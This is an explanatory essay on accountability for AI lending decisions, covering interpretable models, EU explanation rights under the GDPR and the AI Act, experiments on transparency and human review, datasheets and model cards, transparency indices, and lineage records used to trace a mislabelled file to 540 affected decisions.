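Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It may use more than 130 pieces of information. She compares it with three rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check them on paper.

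Rudin explains such results by arguing that people's future behaviour is hard to predict, so many different models fit the data about equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Readability can also improve accuracy, because analysts who understand a model notice when it relies on something absurd and can correct the data. She also points out that vendors have a commercial reason to prefer opaque models, since few customers would pay much for three short rules.

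Her stricter proposal would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. Under the milder proposal, the lender would have to train a points table on the same loans and report both error rates. The comparison is easy to make during development, and a regulator who has it can ask whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of clarity.

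The argument has limits even for lending. It often holds, but not always, and a difference in accuracy too small to matter in a research paper may matter to a bank with a million loans. Finding a readable model can also take more skill and time than training a network.

The argument offers very little for language models. It depends on data columns that each mean something on their own, whereas a single word or pixel means little without the others around it. Much of a neural network's advantage comes from finding useful combinations of them that no analyst specified. Nobody has built a readable model that writes or answers questions nearly as well as a large language model. Size is also an obstacle, even when each part is readable. Bryson compares a very large rule-based system to an orchestral score, from which few people can tell exactly how the music will sound.

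Asking a language model to be more open about its reasons does not make the model readable, and it may make its answers less accurate. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that explicitly instructing models to acknowledge hints raised the rate of acknowledgement from 51.4% to 86.4%, but accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. The models also followed the hints much more often, possibly because the instruction drew attention to them, so the result is weak evidence for a general conflict between openness and accuracy.

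A lender rarely has to choose between a fully opaque system and a fully transparent one. It can use a language model to extract figures from payslips, then use a points table to calculate the score. The extraction remains opaque, but staff can check the figures against the payslips, and anyone can follow the calculation.

### What the law entitles an applicant to see

Bryson mentions that some people think the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges companies to show exactly how their AI systems work. Two of its articles have encouraged this idea. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.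 Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether that phrase created a right to an explanation, and if so, of what.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over explaining an automated credit assessment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay. She complained, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company objected that this was a trade secret, but lost in court in 2019. It had told CK only that the assessment gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was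 very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

CK then tried to enforce the judgment, and a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company had to hand over. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

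The CJEU did not adopt the list. It held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, and that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because few people could understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same weaknesses. They also ruled that a company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

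The law therefore does not entitle applicants to the algorithm, but it may still be disclosed in some cases. If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The judgment also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Disclosure to an authority may do more for accountability than sending formulas to applicants, because an authority can hire someone to check whether the formula matches the explanation.

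The right to an explanation covers only automated decisions, so a lender might argue that its staff make the final choice. An earlier ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA makes that defence harder for companies that calculate scores. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bureau can therefore owe an explanation for another company's refusal.

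Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right against the deployer, in this case the lender. The current text, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most types of high-risk system the Act lists, including credit scoring, if they significantly affect someone who considers the effect harmful. It is broader than the GDPR right because the decision need not be fully automated. But Article 86 does not mention the algorithm, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

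Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act took effect. However, the amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union postponed the rules that classify systems on this list as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Because the right in Article 86 depends on that classification, it is unclear whether a rejected applicant can use it before then. Systems already on the market by the later date also stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, so some applicants may have to wait longer. For now, a rejected applicant in the EU has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

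### Seeing the model and catching its mistakes

Much of the case for explainable AI rests on the idea that people who can see how a model works will use it more wisely. *Explainability won't save AI*, a Brookings essay by the policy researcher Jessica Newman, notes that the field is commonly defined as techniques that let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage AI". Appropriate trust would mean following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

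Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this idea in randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw a clear model, which showed the weight given to each feature, and others saw a black box, which showed only the inputs and the prediction. All versions gave nearly the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

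Participants who saw a clear model with two features were better at working out what it would predict, and in that sense they understood it. But they were no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, as it did with some unusual apartments, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspect information overload, in which participants focused on the weights and paid less attention to the unusual apartments.

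In the 2021 version, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that developers should test interpretable models on people instead of trusting intuition. Their participants, however, had no professional knowledge of property prices and little at stake, and a loan officer with ten years' experience may cope better with the extra information. The study was large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the result, but it does not show that transparency has the same effect in every job.

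A smaller experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), gave a slightly more favourable result. Its 280 participants forecast bicycle demand and could choose whether to use a model. Those who saw a transparent model had an average error of 108.8, compared with 115.9 for those who saw a black box. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the spread within each group was several times larger. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts mattered more. The average error was 128.3 when participants could not change the forecasts and 100.0 when they could change them freely, apparently because people are more willing to use a model they may adjust. The experiment does not replicate the earlier work, because its participants generally struggled to beat the model. It therefore mostly measured whether they would accept good advice, while the 2018 finding concerned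 their ability to reject bad advice.

A human reviewer is there to reject bad advice. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention, and many lenders would meet it by having an employee look at the application and the score again. The experiments give little reason to think that showing this employee the model's weights will help her catch a wrongful refusal, and some reason to fear that it will make her more likely to miss one. The ICO recommends training staff to avoid automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A lender can also measure the problem by adding applications with known errors to the reviewers' queue and recording how many they catch with and without the explanation on screen. A court would learn more about whether human review was real from those figures than from a statement that reviewers had access to explanations.

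Predicting a model's output is still useful. A loan officer who understands the points table can tell an applicant before she applies that a smaller loan would probably pass. Engineers benefit too. Newman cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods, most of them for internal engineering work such as finding spurious correlations. Engineers usually have the time and data to check their suspicions, unlike a reviewer who has to clear forty applications in a morning.

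### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Some official and professional guidance treats explanation as a form of justification. The ICO describes the main aim of explaining an AI decision as "justifying a particular result" to the person affected. Newman quotes a 2018 survey from the engineering association IEEE that lists justifying a system's results as the first goal of explainable AI. Explanation and justification often go together in everyday life, because someone who asks a loan officer to explain a refusal usually expects a good reason.

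An explanation in the technical sense identifies a cause. Suppose an attribution correctly shows that a lender refused an applicant because of her postcode. This explains the refusal, but it does not establish whether the lender should refuse people because of where they live, and a more precise attribution would not help to settle that question.

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) contrasts explanation methods, which describe how a model produced an output, with normative explanations, which give good reasons for a belief or an action and so can justify it to the people affected. Explanation methods do not supply such reasons. A model gives a feature a large weight because doing so produced accurate results in training, and for no other reason. Only the people who chose the data and the target can explain why accuracy on those particular data should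 decide, for example, who gets a loan.

A decision can also be justified without being explained. If a popular school allocates its last places by a fair lottery, nobody can give a reason why one child won and another lost, but the school can justify the result by defending the lottery. Similarly, a lender could in principle defend an opaque model by showing that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the results were fair. This would be a justification, unlike a list of important features, but few rejected applicants would find it satisfying, and in the EU the lender would still have a duty to explain the decision.

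Explaining a decision can do little to make people accept it if they think it is wrong. In 2020, after the pandemic forced the cancellation of school exams in England, the authorities assigned grades using an algorithm that gave weight to each school's past results, which favoured schools in richer areas. The method was simple by the standards of modern AI, and students understood well enough why they had received lower grades than they expected. That understanding led them to protest, and the government abandoned the grades within days.

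The ICO's position is more defensible than its wording suggests, because its process-based explanations cover much more than the cause of one result. An organisation that follows the guidance must show how it chose its data, which definition of fairness it adopted and why, and who was responsible at each step. McDermid and colleagues say any justification must return to these human decisions. Even so, a careful process can produce an indefensible result, and a regulator must be able to say so.

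Explanations still matter, because people often need to know what caused a decision before they can challenge the grounds for it. A loan applicant who never learns that her postcode counted against her has no reason to ask whether it should have. If she asks, the lender has to show what purpose the postcode serves, how much accuracy the model would lose without it, and how the pattern involving postcodes got into the training data. The finished model doesn't contain these answers, so the lender can give them only if someone recorded where the loan data came from and what the tests found.

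## Documents that describe datasets and models

A lender can record such answers in a datasheet for its data and a model card for its model. Both are fairly recent. When Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset. Database researchers had studied data provenance extensively, but people who trained models rarely discussed it.

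### What the documents ask for

A datasheet is a set of questions that a dataset's creator answers in writing. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, lists its seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The lender's datasheet for its past loans would explain why it assembled the dataset, what each entry contains, how staff obtained and altered the information, which uses it suits, who may have a copy, and who will correct mistakes. Staff should start answering while they are still collecting data, because the questions are partly meant to help them notice problems in time to fix them.

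Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards later the same year. According to *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020), one reason was that some systematic errors had been discovered only after people started using the models. A model card describes the model's purpose, training and limits, and gives test results, ideally with separate figures for different groups of people. The lender's vendor would write one before releasing the scoring model, so the lender could check before buying whether the vendor had tested the model on borrowers like its own.

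A lender may decide loan applications using a scoring model, a cut-off score, a language model that reads payslips, and an employee who reviews refusals. A system card describes this whole arrangement. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, which rests on the view that risk depends on how data, model and product fit together. A system card generally covers intended and prohibited uses, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limits and biases.

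| | Datasheet | Model card | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One dataset | One trained model | A complete product |
| Who fills it in | Credit bureau for the credit histories, lender for its own loans | Vendor | Lender, or the vendor if it sells a finished service |
| When | While assembling the data, and after each change | Before each release | Before launch, and after changes to any part |
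| What a reader can decide | Whether the data suit a new purpose | Whether the model suits a given group of applicants | Whether the safeguards cover the model's known weaknesses |

Companies use these names loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their major models, and OpenAI's include results from outside evaluators such as METR. Meta has published 22 system cards about the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft calls its version a Transparency Note, and Google mostly publishes model cards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues warn that the lack of a standard structure will confuse customers who want to compare products. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project has turned these documents into a set of trading cards so that readers can compare models and find gaps in the reporting.

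### A useful entry and an empty one

Suppose two employees of the lender each fill in part of a datasheet for its past loans. The figures here are invented.

| Question | Useful answer | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the dataset contain, and what is missing? | 48,200 personal loans granted from 2018 to 2022. It leaves out 31,000 applicants whom we refused, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. | Historical loan data from internal systems. |
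| How did you collect it? | Branch staff copied details from paper forms until March 2020. Applicants have entered them online since then. Until 2019, borrowers in the northern district paid a reduced interest rate. | We collected the data in the normal course of business. |
| How did you clean it? | One branch had recorded length of service in months. On 4 May 2023 a contractor converted its 2,100 entries to years and deleted 640 duplicates. The script is in the project archive. | We cleaned the data in line with industry best practice. |
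| What should nobody use it for? | Student loans. Only 90 of the borrowers were under 21. | Users must ensure that the data suit their purpose. |

Suppose a regulator finds that a lending model favours applicants from a northern district. If the dataset's documentation records that past borrowers there had cheaper loans, the regulator can see that this may be why they repaid more reliably, and that the model may be wrong about new applicants who will pay the normal rate. The regulator can also check the documentation. For instance, if a contractor prepared the data with a script, the regulator can run that script on the original files.

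The empty answers are probably all true, but they would be just as true of almost any lender's data. A cautious legal department may like them because nobody could prove them wrong. The useful answers are riskier for the lender, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could quote the admission about 31,000 missing people.

In practice, these documents contain many empty answers. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for references to the EU's AI Act. In 955 of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned the Act, the owner claimed to comply, assigned responsibility to somebody else or classified the model under the Act, often in a sentence or two. The researchers concluded that such statements mostly concern who is responsible for compliance, and rarely how anyone achieves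 it.

### How much documentation exists

Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 pages of model documentation on Hugging Face in an early large study of model cards. Only 44.2% of models had a card, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact.

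Cards have since become more common. In September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found card files for 66.4% of about three million models and 71.1% of about one million datasets. More than a million models still had none. The count includes any card file, even a nearly empty one, so it does not show that documentation has become more informative.

Studies of the cards' contents are less encouraging. Kapitsaki examined the cards of 11,682 popular datasets and found that 3.47% described their source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Some creators may describe their sources in a separate research paper, but a lender choosing a dataset would have to find it. When Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against the AI Act's documentation requirements, they usually found technical details but little about safety or interpretability.

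Popular datasets are more likely to have documentation. Yang and colleagues found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Users may prefer well-documented data, or creators may write documentation once people start asking questions.

Licences are a more basic problem, since without one a developer cannot tell whether the creator permits a particular use. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, audited datasets on Hugging Face and GitHub. More than 70% had no licence listed, and the audit also reported mislabelling, with error rates above 50%. A wrong licence can do more damage than a missing one. If the lender's vendor sees no licence, it knows to ask, but if the page wrongly permits commercial use, the vendor may train a product on data released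 only for research.

Anyone who notices a missing licence on Hugging Face can complain in a public comment, but this rarely happens. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions that alleged breaches of the AI Act, several of them about licensing or copyright. One user started ten of them. Other people reported that user as a spammer in three discussions, and repository owners hid two.

### What the largest developers disclose

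Large AI companies have lawyers and technical writers, so they could document their data if they wanted to. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much they publish about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use.

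Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then dispute its result or publish more information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. A low score may therefore partly reflect a company's unwillingness to spend time on the index.

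The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Training data was among the weakest areas.

| Company | Points for how it acquired data (12 indicators) | Points for the data's size, content and availability (5 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
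| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

Companies can meet the indicators with little disclosure. For example, a company can earn a point by naming its five largest sources of licensed data, but only IBM did so, although newspapers had reported many of the deals. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because IBM earned every point on data.

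No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. This makes the test results in model cards less useful, because if the training data included the questions, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that transparency declined. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and the researchers had deliberately made several of them stricter. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model, but did not publish this information in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation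 Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, which most of these companies have since replaced. More recent evidence does not suggest that they have become much more open about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable models that anyone can download came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative requires for a model to count as open source. EU law now requires a public summary of training content, but Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five summaries by 12 January 2026.

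A point in the index also shows that a company disclosed something, but not that the disclosure was correct, so IBM could have scored 95 even if it had misdescribed its data.

### Why documents come out thin

Documents can also lack detail at companies that have nothing to hide. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten did technical work, mostly at large companies, and four were legal and compliance staff in the audit industry.

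The interviewees knew about datasheets and model cards, but their teams usually wrote them after the work was finished. The data and code kept changing, so the documents soon went out of date. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year writing a 200-page compliance report to explain technical work in plain language. The same person often had to work out afterwards why a model used particular fields. The phrase about detective work in the study's title came from this data scientist.

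Responsibility for the documents was often split. Teams that collected data did not always know what mattered for the model, and teams that built the model did not know who had checked the data. At one company, the data team and the legal department each thought the other was reviewing the data team's procedures. The lender could easily have the same problem. Its contractor knows about the deleted duplicates and its branch managers remember the reduced interest rate, but the data scientist who has to fill in the datasheet may know about neither.

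Some facts about a dataset or model may no longer be available when someone asks for them. Interviewees said their tools recorded what had changed between two versions of a model, but not why, or whether the new data came with different legal conditions. Similarly, "Datasheets for Datasets", the paper that proposed datasheets, could not answer some of its own questions about a dataset that other people had made.

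Two interviewees had tried AI assistants, which could summarise code but could not keep documents up to date as the system changed. AI models have improved considerably since then and may now be able to do this. But an assistant that reads the code cannot find out why a manager approved a dataset if nobody wrote the reason down.

Interviewees also described documentation as work that nobody planned for or rewarded until an audit was coming or something had gone wrong. When Wang and Groth asked about a promising outside dataset with incomplete records, several said they would refuse to use it until they knew where it came from. One engineer admitted that the team might experiment with it anyway to see whether it helped. If it did, the team would have a commercial reason not to look closely at its origins.

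The study cannot show how common these problems are, because it had only 14 interviewees, recruited mainly through professional contacts and events. Still, several worked in banking, where staff were more familiar with regulation than in most other industries, so companies with less experience of audits may well do worse.

### Whether documents change what developers do

Requests for documentation can change what companies publish. When developers were first asked to submit reports for the transparency index, in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of these disclosures were easy to make, such as several companies' statements that they had not used human labour to create training data. Publishing more information also does not mean that a company has changed how it builds its models.

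Boyd's experiment, also published as an article in 2021, tested whether a datasheet affects how engineers work. In July 2020, Boyd gave 23 people who worked with or were studying machine learning a fictional assignment from a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted a system that would detect faces on its security cameras, and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. Boyd had chosen them so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white, which would probably make the system less accurate for women and people who did not appear to be white.

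Boyd also gave 11 randomly chosen participants a datasheet. It stated that most of the people in the photographs were white and male, and that they might not have agreed to this use of their pictures. All participants then spent about 25 minutes planning their approach while thinking aloud.

Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven did so while reading the datasheet, sometimes at a technical passage, such as one on how the creators had selected the photographs. Four participants, all with a datasheet, considered replacing the dataset.

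These results are encouraging but weak. Even if datasheets had no effect, groups this small would differ by at least this much about 22% of the time. Boyd also decided which remarks counted as noticing a problem while watching recordings that showed who had a datasheet, and found some hard to classify. The sessions took place during the protests after the killing of George Floyd, when participants may have been thinking about racial bias more than usual.

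The datasheet in the experiment was also unusually good. Boyd had filled it in carefully and stated the dataset's main weaknesses, which few creators do. Engineers who read that a team had cleaned its data "in line with industry best practice" would have much less to react to. Engineers might also not read a datasheet at all, although ten of the 11 participants who received Boyd's did, including three who first put it aside because of its length.

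Asking people directly also worked well. In an interview after the task, Boyd asked participants whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues, and by the end 22 of the 23 had named at least one. The exception was the person who had ignored the datasheet. A lender might therefore get some of the same benefit if a colleague asked this question during each project, though Boyd suspects that people who hear it at every meeting would eventually answer "no" out of habit.

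## Lineage records and logs

A datasheet describes a dataset but doesn't list the models later trained on it. A lender that discovers a mistake in an old loan file needs that list, and can get it from a lineage record, which links each file, model and approval to its sources and to anything later made from it.

### Entities, activities and agents

PROV, the W3C's vocabulary for lineage records, has three basic types. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines an entity as a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a file or a trained model. An activity, such as a training run, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

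The links in a PROV record have past-tense names, such as "used" and "was generated by", because the record describes what happened, which may differ from what a company's policy prescribes. The table contains a small graph for the lender, which adjusts its vendor's scoring model using its own past loans. The details are invented.

| Item | Type | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Source files A, B and C | Entities | C was attributed to a debt-collection agency |
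| Cleaning, 4 May 2023 | Activity | Used A, B and C; was associated with a contractor, who acted on behalf of the lender |
| Dataset 2 | Entity | Was generated by the cleaning; was derived from A, B and C |
| Training run 31 | Activity | Used dataset 2 and the vendor's model; was associated with a data scientist |
| Model 2.1 | Entity | Was generated by run 31; was derived from dataset 2 and the vendor's model |
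| Review, 12 June | Activity | Used model 2.1 and its test results; was associated with the head of credit risk |
| Signed approval | Entity | Was generated by the review |
| Deployment, 15 June | Activity | Used model 2.1, the signed approval and a cut-off of 0.75; was associated with the operations team |

An investigator can follow the links in a lineage graph backwards from a deployment to find the data and people behind a live model, or forwards from a source file to find every model the file may have affected. The forward search is only reliable if the graph is complete, since a single unrecorded training run could cause it to miss an affected model.

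The graph needs "was derived from" as well as "used" because an activity can use something that has no effect on the result. W3C gives the example of paint that an artist mixes but never applies to the canvas. Similarly, a cleaning script might open a file and reject every row in it. PROV has no test for derivation, so whoever writes the record has to judge whether the result was derived from what the activity used.

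A PROV record is a set of claims. Two people can make conflicting claims about the same dataset, and both are valid PROV, according to the documentation for prov, a software library for writing these records. But the standard lets people treat a group of claims as an entity with its own author and date, so a regulator can at least find out who wrote the record and when.

*AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) combines PROV with tools for version control and experiment tracking in a working system for medical models. The paper demonstrates the system on a model that outlines lesions in prostate MRI scans, using data from a project with more than 14,300 patients. The design covers the people who prepared the data as well as the files, because a radiologist's experience can affect the quality of the outlines from which a model learns. To save space, the system keeps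 details of the final model but not of the other training runs. That is sensible for a hospital, but a regulator could not use such a record to check whether the developers had rejected a fairer model.

### Fingerprints, version control and bills of materials

A file name doesn't reliably identify an item in the graph, because anyone can replace the file and keep the name. A hash is a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of the text "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash of file C today matches the hash recorded in the graph, the lender can be confident that this is the file the contractor used.

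Version control records a project's whole history. Git, the most common system, gives each saved state of a project an identifier computed from its contents and the previous state's identifier, so changing an old state would alter every later identifier. Git handles very large files poorly, so teams often store their data with tools such as DVC or lakeFS. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that these tools produce a permanent reference to one state of a dataset. A training run can refer to that state while other staff keep editing the data.

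Many records still rely on labels such as "version 12". Azarang's survey found no platform that fingerprints a system's whole configuration by default. Azarang is mainly concerned with companies where AI agents write most of the code and people approve its release. In such companies, the platform's automatic records may be the only ones. The organisation whose problems prompted the study had recorded the wrong release label for twelve releases in a row, although every fingerprint in the same record was correct. In one of its builds, all fourteen records of the evidence for a release left blank the field that should have identified the version they described.

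Research that Azarang cites found that 40.87% of changes to model weights on the largest model-sharing platform appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. Eleven of the 27 platforms for models and agents in Azarang's survey record some lineage by default, but several of them, including Amazon's SageMaker, identify data by its storage address, so the record would stay the same if someone replaced the file at that address. The survey relies on vendors' documentation, so actual practice could be worse.

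A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product, and software companies use one to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The lists can be long. Cesarano and Monperrus put together a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. These projects directly required 4,664 software packages, and counting the packages those required in turn brought the total to 11,508, with about 392 million lines of code. A company using this set would have chosen only about a fifth of that code itself. Early in 2026, attackers published a version of LiteLLM (a program that connects applications to language models) that stole cloud credentials. With an up-to-date bill of materials, a company could have searched for that version in minutes.

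An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. The lender's vendor could supply a machine-searchable one, and the lender could check it whenever a data broker admitted to an error. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that these lists describe components individually and don't link them into a graph. The lender might learn that the broker's data went into the vendor's product, but it would still have to ask which versions of the model were built with that data.

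### From one mislabelled file to 540 decisions

Suppose that a year later the debt-collection agency admits that it swapped two codes in file C, so 1,900 borrowers who repaid their loans appear as defaulters. The lender has made 120,000 loan decisions in that year, using several versions of its model. These figures are invented too.

The lender first compares hashes to confirm that the agency means the file its contractor used. It then follows the links forwards and finds that only dataset 2 was derived from file C, only training run 31 used dataset 2, and that run produced model 2.1. The deployment record shows when model 2.1 was in use, but dates alone are not enough to identify its decisions, because companies often introduce a new version gradually and run it alongside the old one. The lender's log records the model version used for each application, and model 2.1 decided 18,000 of them.

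The error may have made no difference to most of these applicants. Someone with a high income and a perfect credit history would probably have got the loan anyway. To find out who was affected, the lender corrects the labels in file C, reruns the cleaning script, retrains the model with the recorded settings and runs it on the stored data from the 18,000 applications. With the same cut-off, 540 decisions (3%) change, 430 from refusal to approval and 110 from approval to refusal.

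| Step | Records that make it possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm which file was wrong | Hashes of the source files | File C |
| Find the models trained on it | Lineage graph | Model 2.1 |
| Find the decisions those models made | Log with the model version for each decision | 18,000 of 120,000 |
| Build a corrected model | Original files, scripts, vendor's model and training settings | Corrected version of model 2.1 |
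| Decide the same cases again | Stored inputs and the cut-off | 540 changed decisions |

Without the lineage graph, the lender would have had to suspect all 120,000 decisions. With the graph and the log but not the applicants' data, it could have narrowed them only to the 18,000. It could have asked those people to apply again, but their incomes and credit histories would have changed, and about 97% of them would have reapplied unnecessarily.

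The 540 decisions are those that depended on the error in file C. Not all of them were wrongful, because the corrected model also makes mistakes, and some of the 430 people it would approve would not have repaid.

### Where the trail breaks

The rerun shows the effect of the corrected labels only if nothing else makes the new model differ from the old one. This condition usually holds for a simple scoring formula but not for a large neural network. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The processors that train neural networks may add numbers in a different order each time, and the differences grow over millions of training steps. Cesarano and Monperrus note that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

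The lender can estimate the size of this effect by retraining the model several times on the uncorrected file. If each retraining changes about 90 of the 18,000 decisions, some of the 540 changes are probably noise, although the lender cannot tell which from a single rerun. It could train several models on the corrected file and give priority to applicants whom most of those models would approve.

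The same randomness makes it harder for outsiders to check how a company trained its model. With ordinary software, an independent expert can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes, and a mismatch suggests tampering. With a model, even an honest repeat of the training run would produce a mismatch, so the hash identifies the file but is not evidence of how the company trained it. Nobody can recreate a lost record of a training run by training again, and outsiders need other evidence, such as attestations or statistical tests, to detect a false one.

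Lineage also breaks where data or models pass between companies. In the lender's graph, the vendor's model has no links to what it was built from. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, observed that a company may be unable to comply with conditions on a supplier's data because it never learned of them.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. But no software connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could produce a complete list of them.

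Models also have more complicated ancestries than those in the lender's graph. Developers can average the weights of several existing models to create a new one, or train a small model to imitate a large one, so a search has to cover every parent. They also compress models to make them run faster, which can change the models' answers, but customers often keep using the old name for the compressed version.

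When a company rents a model over the internet, the provider can change the model without notice and stop offering the earlier version. A lender that used such a model to recommend decisions could have perfect logs and still be unable to rerun its 18,000 cases.

Cesarano and Monperrus want companies to exchange signed, machine-readable statements about where models come from, revealing only the facts others need. They acknowledge that providers have reasons to resist, including confidential licences, trade secrets and the fear of lawsuits, so a law or a contract would probably be needed to make them cooperate.

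Lineage records also tend to omit the reasons for people's choices, as Wang and Groth's interviewees found with their own tools. Singh and colleagues note that people have to write these reasons down by hand. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, found a similar gap in the documents of four urban-planning AI projects that had consulted the public. The documents mostly described people's contributions in narrative form, and an auditor could seldom trace those contributions from one version or supplier to the next.

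Approvals are easier to record. In Azarang's survey, 13 of the 20 software-release platforms log by default who approved a release and when, compared with eight of the 27 platforms for models and agents. With those times, a company could automatically check whether a manager signed before or after the test results arrived, though not whether the manager had read them. Azarang found no framework that makes this check.

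### Following a decision through a running system

The lender could rerun its cases only because it had logged more than each applicant's score. It needs a wider kind of record, which Singh and colleagues call "decision provenance". This covers the chain of inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, across all the systems involved. They proposed it because research on algorithmic accountability focused on the model, although many decisions depend on data that pass through several organisations' systems.

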